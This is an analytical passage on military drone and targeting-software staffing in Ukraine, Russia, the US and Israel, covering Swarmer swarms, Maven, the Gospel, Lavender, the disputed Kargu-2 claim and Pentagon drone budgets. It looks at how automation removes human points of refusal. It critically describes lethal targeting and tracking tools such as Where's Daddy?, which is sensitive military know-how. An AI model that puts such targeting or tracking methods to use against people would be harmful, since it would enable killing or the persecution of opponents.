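Small drones need far fewer people each. A typical FPV crew has a pilot, a navigator who follows the map and the reconnaissance video, a technician who arms and repairs the drones, and often a driver. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), in a study of Ukraine's drone warfare, use "the crew" to mean the military together with the volunteers, charities and drone schools that support it. Many of those people are not on a military payroll, so any staffing ratio that counts only soldiers is too low.

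Ground robots also need support staff. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post describes a workshop where NC13's mechanics prepare explosive robots for the front, and similar workshops have opened along the whole line. Zinkevych told Tucha that a separate unit, NOVA, handles supply and evacuation for the 3rd Assault Brigade. NC13 carried out roughly 560 actions in nine months, or about two a day, but the number of people per action can't be calculated because its published statistics leave out its headcount.

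National figures have the same gap. In April 2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that drone units were flying or driving more than 11,000 combat missions a day and had hit over 150,000 verified targets in March, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia plans to increase its unmanned systems forces to 165,000 personnel* (2026). That is just under one target for every two missions, though some missions were presumably reconnaissance. He didn't say how many crews this took. If we assume, purely for illustration, that a crew of four can manage five missions a day, 11,000 missions would take 2,200 crews, or 8,800 people on duty, and perhaps twice that with rest and rotation.

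### Ukraine's drone branch

One part of Ukraine's drone force publishes enough data for a rough ratio. According to OSW (2025), a Warsaw think tank, army brigades formed the first drone assault companies at the start of 2023, and in June 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, now under Robert Brovdi.

Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Drone Forces Will Be Double-Trouble for Russia* reported that in autumn 2025 Brovdi set out to double the Unmanned Systems Forces from 15,000 people to 30,000. He wanted pilots, mechanics and support staff, and was willing to take wounded soldiers, soldiers absent without leave and men hiding from the draft. ArmyInform's *From regiments to brigades* (2025) says the branch accepts only volunteers and that transfers from other units require mutual consent. Half of the 15,000 vacancies were for civilian specialties. In Rarog's recruitment notice,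 *15,000 new vacancies in the Unmanned Systems Forces*, Brovdi says the branch has "drones waiting for pilots".

The same notice credits the branch with 35% of all verified enemy casualties, with 2% of the personnel. By June 2026 the figures were about a third and 2.5%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Second drone brigade in two months*, which notes that Reuters could not verify them. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) gives 13,468 Russian soldiers hit by the branch in September. That is 41% of the defence ministry's count for all drones that month, and 29% of the General Staff's total for all weapons. The claim of a third is therefore roughly consistent with other official Ukrainian numbers.

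The comparison with 2% is misleading, however. It implies that a member of the branch causes about 26 times as many casualties as the average soldier elsewhere (17.5% of casualties per 1% of personnel, against 0.66%). But the other 98% includes cooks, medics, air defence crews and the infantry whose positions Russian soldiers have to cross open ground to attack. It also includes most of the army's other drone crews. In October 2026 the Ground Forces presented their own Drone Forces, which are not a separate branch, and credited drones with up to 80% of hits on enemy soldiers, Укрінформ reported.

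If 15,000 people were 2% of the armed forces, then 2.5% was about 19,000 in June 2026, or nearer 23,000 if the armed forces number around 900,000, as officials have suggested. The branch reported hitting 7,682 targets in the first three days of December, or 2,560 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Unmanned Systems Forces Set New Record* (2026). That is seven to nine people in the branch for each target hit per day. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, because the branch has been recruiting since June. A "target" may also be quite modest. Of the 2,667 hit on 3 December, 875 were soldiers, 769 were shelters and dugouts, 423 were other drones and two were armoured vehicles.

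### Russia's drone branch

Russia announced its own Unmanned Systems Forces in December 2024 and formally established them in November 2025. Ukrainian intelligence put them at about 80,000 people in January 2026. *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500* (Terajima, 2026) reports 101,000 by April and a target of 165,500 for the end of the year. *Moscow's Three University Pipelines for Drone War* (Panchokha) gives an estimate of 114,000 by early May and reports that Moscow wants 210,000 by 2030.

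A Russian deputy defence minister admitted in July that only 8,000 recruited specialists had finished training in the first half of the year, though the unmanned systems branch needed roughly 34,400 to meet its goal. That same month Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, announced that about 40,000 people had entered the branch (RIA Novosti, *Около 40 тысяч военных поступили на службу в войска беспилотных систем*, 2026). Both figures could be right if most of the newcomers were still in training or had transferred from existing units.

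The defence ministry has gone into schools and universities to find more recruits. The Insider's *There's no catch* (2026) counted at least 24 ministry posts about recruiting events in six months. At these events, students handle drones, talk by video link with a former classmate at the front, and hear about pay, academic leave and bonuses for destroying Ukrainian equipment. Since September, 19 transport universities have had to teach a basic course on uncrewed systems.

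By these estimates, Russia's branch was five or six times the size of Ukraine's in mid-2026. The comparison is loose because each army defines its drone branch differently. Russia also publishes no count of hits like DELTA's, so we can't calculate its number of people per target. The two armies, which use more uncrewed weapons than any others, are short of people to run them and are recruiting tens of thousands more.

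### One operator, several drones

Software could ease the shortage by letting one person direct a group of drones. The best-known version comes from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, and usually uses three drones. The operator marks out a search area and orders an attack once the drones find a target, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report. One drone scouts, identifies the target and plots a route. The other two are large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs along a trench, with software setting the exact moment of release. Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, says in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) that drones can also hand targets to one another and determine which one carries the right payload.

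How much the software decides depends on when the operator gives the order. If she waits to see what the scout has found, she chooses the target and the software handles only routes and timing, so the decision share is zero. If she orders the drones in advance to attack whatever they find in an area, the software chooses the target within it. The published descriptions fit either arrangement, but *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* mentions a screen for authorising the use of force, which suggests that a person normally approves the attack.

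Kupriienko says the software cuts the crew for three drones from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. A Ukrainian officer who has used it gave the same figures to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter. That is still one person per drone. Larger groups would need fewer people per drone if the crew stayed the same size. The officer said other units had flown up to eight drones together, and tests had reached 25. Swarmer designed the software for up to 690 and was preparing a trial with 100 or more. No independent test has confirmed the crew figures, which also seem to leave out the people who charge the batteries, load the bombs and repair the aircraft.

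| Case | People | Work | Staffing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator or Reaper | 170 | One continuous patrol | 170 per patrol |
| Global Hawk | 260 | One continuous patrol | 260 per patrol (100 without imagery analysts) |
| Ukrainian group of three drones, ordinary control | 9 | Three drones | 3 per drone |
| The same group with Swarmer | 3 | Three drones | 1 per drone |
| Eight drones with Swarmer, if the crew stays at three | 3 | Eight drones | 0.4 per drone |
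| Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces | 19,000 to 23,000 | 2,560 targets a day | 7 to 9 per daily target |

The rows cover different kinds of work, and only the first two and the last include support staff. A Reaper watches a valley for a year, whereas a quadcopter bombs one trench and returns. The fair comparison is between the two crews that each operate three drones, where one needs two-thirds fewer people than the other.

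Hardly any of the war works this way yet. By September 2025, Kupriienko had counted more than 70,000 operations with his software, about six days' worth of missions at the rate Syrskyi gave the following spring. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes current technology as one operator controlling several platforms, and judges that swarms have not been used in combat on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. Swarmer's stated goal is "to replace all UAV operators", according to another issue of Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

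### Operators far from their victims

A Reaper patrol employs 170 people, but once an aircraft is overhead, a commander needs only the pilot to release a missile and the sensor operator to hold the laser on the target. The compliance threshold is therefore two people, or three including the commander. If one crew refuses, the commander can ask the next shift.

Whether such a crew is less likely to refuse than an infantry squad depends partly on how distance from the victim affects obedience. The best-known evidence is still Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s, collected in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). An experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. The share who went to the maximum was 65% when the victim was in another room, 40% when he was in the same room, and 30% when the volunteer had to press his hand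 onto the shock plate. In "Technologically facilitated remoteness increases killing behavior" (2017), Abraham Rutchick and colleagues had volunteers operate a machine that they thought was killing ladybirds. Those who ran it remotely chose to kill more.

A drone pilot only partly fits this pattern, because he is far from his victim but sees him clearly, sometimes for days before the strike. American drone crews have reported post-traumatic stress, and in 2015 four former Air Force drone personnel condemned the strikes in an open letter to President Obama. Such distress leads people to resign more visibly than it leads them to disobey. Many Reaper operators have resigned, but resigning does not stop a mission already under way.

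Two other variations of Milgram's experiment are more relevant to drone forces. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the volunteers obeyed to the end, and some lied to him about the shocks they were giving. The soldiers who dawdled on their way across Seoul were also out of their generals' sight. A drone operator, by contrast, is often kilometres from his victim, while his superior may be standing behind him or watching the same video. In the other variation, a second person threw the switch while the volunteer did a supporting task, and 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. This suggests mechanics, planners and analysts would refuse even less often than pilots, as Berkowitz supposed. Critics have since argued that many of Milgram's volunteers suspected the shocks were fake, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall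 pattern.

FPV drones miss so often that a pilot who wanted to spare someone could blame jamming, and a commander could not easily prove otherwise. If guidance software made most attacks succeed, that excuse would be harder to believe.

### Mechanics and commanders

Support staff can sometimes stop a drone operation in time by refusing to work. A technician arms each FPV drone shortly before it flies, so his refusal takes effect at once. A Reaper can stay up for about a day, so a patrol could continue for about that long after its ground crews stopped work. Their refusal would have taken effect too late in Seoul, but it might stop a crackdown that went on for weeks.

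Commanders can also refuse, though a separate drone branch may leave fewer of them between the ruler and the crews. Most of the Russian drone brigades listed in Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) belong to military districts or the airborne forces, but two, the 50th and Grom Kaskad, are in the reserve of the supreme commander-in-chief, Vladimir Putin. An order to these two brigades would pass through fewer generals who might stall. However, armies have long kept central reserves for ordinary military reasons, and nothing suggests that Russia formed these brigades for use at home.

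### Network owners and software suppliers

Companies can refuse too. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive naval drones, steered through Starlink, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, where SpaceX had not enabled coverage. Ukrainian officials urgently asked for it, but Elon Musk declined, and the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had ordered existing coverage switched off, but later corrected the account.

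Here one businessman stopped an attack that Ukrainian commanders had approved and operators were willing to carry out. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered Starlink coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX used the same power against Russia by blocking terminals that Russian troops were using without permission.

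Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic kept its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and said current models were too unreliable for such weapons. At the end of February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

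The refusal was expensive, but the Pentagon still had AI because a rival was ready to sign. Agencies got six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that replacing it takes longer than signing a contract. Someone who needed the software for one night would not have time to replace it. But he would also be unlikely to ask the supplier's permission, and a contract restriction cannot by itself stop a machine.

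Reliance on a few suppliers can spread power or concentrate it, depending on what would otherwise restrain the ruler. Suppose, as an invented example, that an operation needs 80 of 100 drone crews, and each crew independently has a 10% chance of refusing. On average ten refuse, and the operation goes ahead 99.9% of the time. If all the crews also depend on one network whose owner has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance of failure rises from about 0.1% to about 10%. But if software then replaces the crews, the ruler has only the owner to persuade. Real crews may also refuse together, as the officers in Seoul did, and a single owner cannot replace that collective refusal.

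The owner's nationality also matters. Ukraine could not compel SpaceX, but an American president can use contracts, regulators and emergency powers against an American company. The American government therefore has some power over foreign armies that rely on Starlink, and a company is least able to refuse its own government.

A supplier can also refuse only while the customer still depends on it. SpaceX can withdraw Starlink in the middle of an attack, and a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can likewise cut off access. A guidance module installed on a drone keeps working even if its maker later objects, unless it needs updates or a licence check. Even the people who launched the V2Us without modems could not have switched them off in flight.

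## Targeting software in the US and Israeli forces, and the Libyan claim

Before an air strike, analysts, such as those who study video from a Reaper drone, work out what is worth hitting. Software can now do much of this work, while people still fire the weapons. An army that adopts the software may therefore need fewer analysts but just as many people to fire weapons.

### From raw data to a strike

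Targeting software uses data such as satellite images, drone video, radar, phone records and lists of names. Some programs detect objects, for instance by marking every vehicle in an image that looks like a rocket launcher. Others score people by comparing what an intelligence service knows about each person with its records of known militants. Both kinds produce a list that the software can rank. A person reviews the entries, and an officer assigns a weapon to each approved target and orders the strike.

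The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how an operator uses it. One American command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision programs search the incoming images and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. When a user selects a target, Maven lists the aircraft and other weapons in the area and ranks them, taking into account time to strike, distance and fuel required. The user can order the strike and watch the result from the same screen.

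Staff used to move this information between separate systems by hand, sometimes as printouts. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, recalled people "literally moving detections left and right" across eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven in 2017, said that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it.

Engineers were the first to object to Maven. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, but Palantir took over soon afterwards and the project continued. Maven's language features later ran on Claude, the model at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

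### Twenty people instead of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the most quoted estimate of how much labour Maven saves. The estimate concerns the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent strikes in the 2003 Iraq war, which many consider the most efficient in American history. The earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

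The Scarlet Dragon exercises began in 2020, according to MeriTalk (2024). Participants practise the whole sequence of finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, discarding those they may not lawfully attack, ranking the rest, assigning them to firing units and firing. The exercises start with simple simulations and end with live rounds fired at practice targets. Engineers sit beside the soldiers, and the developers revise the software in 90-day cycles.

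Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. She was studying how the Army built the software, and she gives no data or source for the comparison with Iraq. She also doesn't say which measure of performance the corps matched, such as targets per hour, time from detection to firing, or the share of correct identifications.

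Her wording also seems to compare different groups. The 20 people were in the cell, but the 2,000 she says the Iraq cell benefitted from may include analysts and liaison officers working elsewhere. Maven has many people working outside the cell too. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, worked on it, and some sent engineers to exercises and deployments. Practice targets also don't hide among civilians or shoot back, and nobody dies if the cell misidentifies one.

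Cukor's off-the-cuff percentages allow a rough check of the hundredfold saving. If gathering data took 97% of the work and software eliminated all of it, a staff of 2,000 would shrink to 60. Reaching 20 would also require cutting two-thirds of the remaining analysis, which suggests that faster data handling alone can't explain the saving. The exercise makes it believable that a small cell can put many targets through the procedure once the data arrive on one screen, but it doesn't show that an army at war could dismiss 99% of its targeting staff.

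The claim has since circulated without further evidence. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeated it in 2024, and CSIS quotes it as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but both took it from Probasco.

The Army also hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. That would allow 72 seconds per decision if all 20 people in the cell did nothing else, or 18 seconds if only five of them had the authority to decide.

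At that speed a reviewer has little chance to catch the software's mistakes, and Maven made many in its early years. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that the corps's human analysts identified objects correctly about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with worse results in snow. Probasco found that soldiers sometimes switched off an algorithm when they noticed that its accuracy had dropped. The software has improved since then, but an operator can only notice such a drop and respond to it if she has time to compare the software's output with the picture.

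### Maven in 2025 and 2026

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. It had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps widened access for its own personnel on 1 October. The Coast Guard is also pursuing the system.

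These are numbers of accounts, and many users probably aren't involved in choosing targets, since Maven also shows where friendly forces are and handles requests to share intelligence with allies. The Pentagon has not published how many targeting analysts it employed before and after Maven, so outsiders cannot calculate the change in the staffing ratio.

The system's first major war was the American campaign against Iran in 2026. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. Stanley said it helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

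It is unclear how much of this was due to Maven. Planners can prepare the targets for the first day of a war months in advance, when speed matters least. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Software is more likely to have helped later in the campaign, when crews had to find new targets and launchers that had moved. Even then, the Pentagon seems to have used the time it saved to hit more targets, much as better cameras on the Global Hawk gave analysts more to watch. Striking 340 targets a day still takes aircrews, mechanics and people to load the bombs.

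The next step may be software that proposes options without a request from an analyst. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, June 2026) reports on one such tool and on persistent concerns about how much power to give it.

### The Gospel

Israel's army has used software on a comparable scale to choose targets in Gaza. Its best-known systems are the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings to bomb, and Lavender, which marks people as targets. Most public information about both comes from two investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call.

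The first, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared in late 2023 and relied on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The army had already said that the Gospel used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had also told an interviewer that the army's AI produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas officers had at times created 50 a year in Gaza. His figures imply a rate more than 700 times higher, but they compare days of war with quiet years.

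The army still used a large staff to produce targets at the faster pace. Kochavi said its targets division, created in 2019, had hundreds of officers and soldiers. One of them told Abraham that they worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

In earlier wars, a shortage of targets limited the bombing. Abraham's sources said that the air force ran out of targets with military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. The analysts' slow work therefore restrained the air force, though nobody had intended it as a safeguard. The army's counts show that the pace of attacks rose in 2023.

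| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| Gaza, October to November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The daily rate in 2023 was two to four times that of the earlier campaigns, and the army sustained it for longer than all but one of them had lasted. Software was only part of the reason, because commanders had also relaxed their rules after Hamas's attack of 7 October. In the first five days, half of the targets were what intelligence officers called "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. The same officers said they could now attack the homes of junior militants, which the army had seldom approved before. People chose to attack these kinds of targets, and the Gospel supplied enough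 addresses for them to do so.

### Lavender

The second investigation, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from the records of known militants and looked for similar traits in others, such as sharing a messaging group with a militant or changing phones often. Officers chose the score above which a person became a target. At its peak the list of targets had 37,000 names, and the number changed whenever that cutoff changed.

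About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. According to Abraham's sources, the army then approved the automatic use of the list, and officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day, mainly checking that the person was a man. He said he added nothing except a stamp of approval. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted officers when they entered their homes, where the air force often bombed them with their families.

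An error rate of 10% across the whole list would mean 3,700 people with no real link to Hamas, but the true number could be higher or lower. The sample tested whether people had links to Hamas, a looser standard than being a fighter, so it could have counted a police officer or a clerk as a correct identification. The error rate must also depend on the threshold, because lowering it adds people who resemble known militants less closely. A check at one threshold is therefore weak evidence of the error rate at a lower one.

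The army denied the central allegation, saying it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. The Conversation reports that the army told the Guardian Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The army also said its rules required analysts to "conduct independent examinations" of each target, and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

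Nover pointed out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. The army's claim that it does not use AI to identify militants is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 public lecture that Abraham found. In it, the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that used a list of known militants to find other "dangerous people", and said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. He added that people made the final decisions.

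The army's statement that analysts must check each target does not fully contradict the officers' accounts, because analysts could follow that rule and spend only 20 seconds on each check. The review time is the weaker part of the allegations, since it comes from anonymous officers who may have worked under different commanders. Nobody has published logs showing how long reviews usually took.

Later reporting has added background but has not settled this. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes data that the organisation found online in May 2024, where the army had posted them, apparently by mistake. The data came from software for monitoring evacuations and estimating how many civilians an attack would harm, so they confirm that the army relies on such tools but do not show how accurate Lavender is. In December 2024 *The Washington Post* reported an internal finding that some of the army's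 language software misunderstood Arabic slang, and complaints that Unit 8200 had favoured engineers over Arabic-speaking analysts.

### Does a review of seconds count as a decision?

An officer approved each name in Gaza, so the share of targeting decisions made by autonomous systems was zero if any individual approval counts as a human decision. If approval counts only when the officer could have refused, the share may have been close to 100% for the junior militants whom Lavender marked.

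How long a person takes doesn't by itself settle whether they made the decision. A rifleman may have less than a second to decide whether to fire, and no one doubts that he has decided, but he can see the person in front of him. The officer in Abraham's account saw a name and a score, and didn't have to find out where the score came from. Lucy Suchman, who studies how people relate to machines, has criticised the Gospel as part of an "algorithmic intensification" of military killing.

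Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the officer was only the last of many people involved. Others had chosen the training data, set the threshold, checked the sample and decided how many civilian deaths to accept. The fact that people made each of these general choices is a good argument for holding commanders responsible, but it doesn't show that anyone made a decision about a particular man.

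A better test is how often reviewers reject the software's targets, and whether they reject the right ones. Suppose software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Reviewers who reject 90 of those 100 are making decisions, even if they work quickly. If they approve all 1,000, the outcome would be the same without them. Checking whether the target is a man falls in between. It would catch a woman marked because she used her brother's phone, but not a man marked for the same reason. Neither Israel nor the United States publishes its rejection rates.

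Some experimental evidence suggests that reviewers defer too readily. In "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft, some of them with advice from an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to trust it too much, and those who knew more were less inclined to. The participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, while an intelligence officer has training but is also under pressure from a superior to clear a queue of targets.

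Even perfunctory approval offers some protection against an unlawful order, because the officer responsible can refuse to give it. But a short review makes her easy to replace. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours, so five officers could approve the entire list in a working week. At an hour each, the list would take more than 900 officers a week. A commander can find five willing people in almost any army, and if one of them refuses, the other four can finish her share in an extra day or so.

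### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A much-repeated story from Libya is about a weapon that supposedly needed no approval. In 2020 Turkey was helping Libya's UN-recognised government fight the forces of the warlord Khalifa Haftar. The weapons it supplied included the Kargu-2, a small drone that the Turkish state-owned company STM designed to circle over an area and dive into a target.

The Libyan claim comes from two paragraphs of a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo. The Panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. In the next paragraph, the Panel wrote that both kinds of weapon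 continually harassed the retreating troops.

The Panel evidently believed that autonomous weapons had taken part, but it described no particular attack and gave no date, place or victim. The word "or" leaves it unclear which machines hit the convoys, and Turkey had also supplied larger drones that crews flew remotely. The sentence about connectivity describes what the weapons could do. A drone can attack without a data link after a person has picked its target, as drones with terminal guidance do in Ukraine, though the Panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that it meant something more independent. The Panel referred readers to an annex with an infographic for details of the Kargu-2.

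Journalists noticed the passage in May 2021. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers. Further down, it said that this would probably be the first known killing by such a weapon "if confirmed", and that it was unclear whether anyone had died. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* and *The New York Times*' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* also noted that the Panel gave no details of deaths. The United Nations declined to comment to *The New York Times*.

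In its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots announced that the UN had revealed the use of autonomous weapons, without mentioning the doubts. It quoted the Panel's sentence but replaced the words about uncrewed combat aircraft with an ellipsis, so readers couldn't see that the Panel had offered an alternative.

The date also became more definite in retelling. Al-Monitor (2021) wrote that the drone was likely used in March 2020. The Panel's account starts in March, when the government announced its offensive, but then describes the retreat without giving dates. Its table of embargo violations lists the Kargu-2 under 27 May 2020, the date the Panel identified the transfer. The drones could have arrived earlier, but the passage does not link them to March.

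STM had advertised the Kargu-2's ability to select and engage targets with machine learning. After the news spread, its chief executive told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button. The company had a commercial reason for both statements, so neither is strong evidence. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, a legal commentary from the US military academy at West Point, refers only to a "possible use", and the evidence supports no more than that. The evidence for autonomous attacks by Russia's V2U is much stronger, because Ukraine recovered drones that had no modem to receive an operator's commands.

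The Panel's table also lists a better candidate for an autonomous attack, the Israeli Harpy, which received hardly any attention. The Harpy, which dates from around 1990, is a drone that searches for radar signals and dives at their source without human approval. If one struck an air defence radar in Libya, that was an autonomous attack by most definitions, though it targeted a machine whose crew was nearby.

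### Analysts who might object

Even if every retelling of the Libyan story were true, we would learn little from it about how far rulers depend on soldiers. A few drones would have selected their own targets in a campaign that Turkish officers planned and Libyan infantry fought. The software used in Gaza changed that dependence more, even though people approved the targets and flew the aircraft, because it took over work that had required many people who understood what they were doing.

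Some of those people had objected in the past. In January 2003, after suicide bombers killed 23 people in Tel Aviv, Israel's leaders planned to bomb a Fatah building in Gaza. They wanted people to be inside, and a young officer in Unit 8200 had to confirm when they were. Ronen Bergman writes in *Rise and Kill First* (2018) that the officer considered the order illegal and withheld the confirmation, and the air force did not strike. His superiors removed him from his post. In 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of the unit signed a public letter refusing to take part in its surveillance of Palestinians.

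Israeli pilots have objected too. In July 2002 the air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of a Hamas commander, killing him and 16 others, 11 of them children. The following year, after the public had learned who died, 27 pilots signed a letter refusing to attack populated areas. A pilot on a mission usually has coordinates and an assurance that someone has checked the target, so he depends on the analysts to know whether he has a reason to refuse.

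Such refusals were rare, and analysts do not always restrain targeting. One of Abraham's sources trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly", he said, and that made it easier. He may have been right that a grieving analyst would add names out of revenge, which software with a strict threshold could prevent. But in his account, the commanders set the threshold and wanted more targets.

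The officer in 2003 could stop the strike because the air force needed a person to tell it when the building was occupied. The program Where's Daddy? automates almost exactly that task. It would also be useful against political opponents. A program that reported when each person on a list got home could have replaced the two officials who, by their own accounts, would not help Yoon's side find politicians in December 2024.

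## The Pentagon's budget and command for autonomous warfare

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for about $54 billion to buy and run uncrewed machines. The money would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that had received $225.9 million the year before. Congress first has to appropriate the money, officials then have to commit it to contracts ("obligate" it, in budget language), and manufacturers have to deliver working machines. DAWG's predecessor fell short at the delivery stage.

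### Replicator's shortfall

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023. She argued that China's main advantage was having more ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon would respond by fielding thousands of "attritable" drones, cheap enough to lose in large numbers, within 18 to 24 months. It planned to spend roughly $500 million in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025.

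The deadline passed in August 2025. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones rather than the thousands planned. According to the newspaper's sources, some models were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build in the numbers required. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could direct many drones from different manufacturers at once. The Pentagon has published no full count of deliveries. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, Replicator met less than half of its target.

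More money would have helped Replicator with the price of its drones, but not necessarily with their reliability or the software. DAWG inherited these problems when it absorbed Replicator in 2025. There is no public count of what DAWG has delivered, and DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* describes Pentagon officials as tight-lipped about its progress.

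### Why reports give $53.6, $54.6 and $75 billion

The Pentagon split DAWG's $54.6 billion request for 2027 between two bills, with $1 billion in the ordinary annual budget and $53.6 billion in a separate reconciliation bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. A larger total of $74.6 billion comes from Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, who added $21 billion to the $53.6 billion. The $21 billion is for munitions, defences against drones, and advanced systems such as uncrewed jets that fly alongside fighters. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) counts the full $54.6 billion for DAWG in its $75 billion total, which would leave slightly less than $21 billion for the rest.

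DAWG's request was about 242 times what it received in 2026, but that figure greatly exaggerates the growth in drone spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covered "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, maintenance and training. In the previous year's request, most funding for these efforts was outside DAWG. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, so the comparable increase is closer to fourfold, though the two categories may not match exactly.

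The annual increase could be even smaller, because DAWG would have up to five years to spend the money, with an option to finish in two. Spread evenly over five years, $53.6 billion is $10.7 billion a year, less than the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026 (though some of the 2026 money could also be spent in later years). The official expected heavier spending in the early years, followed by a reduction that would keep factories open without producing too many drones.

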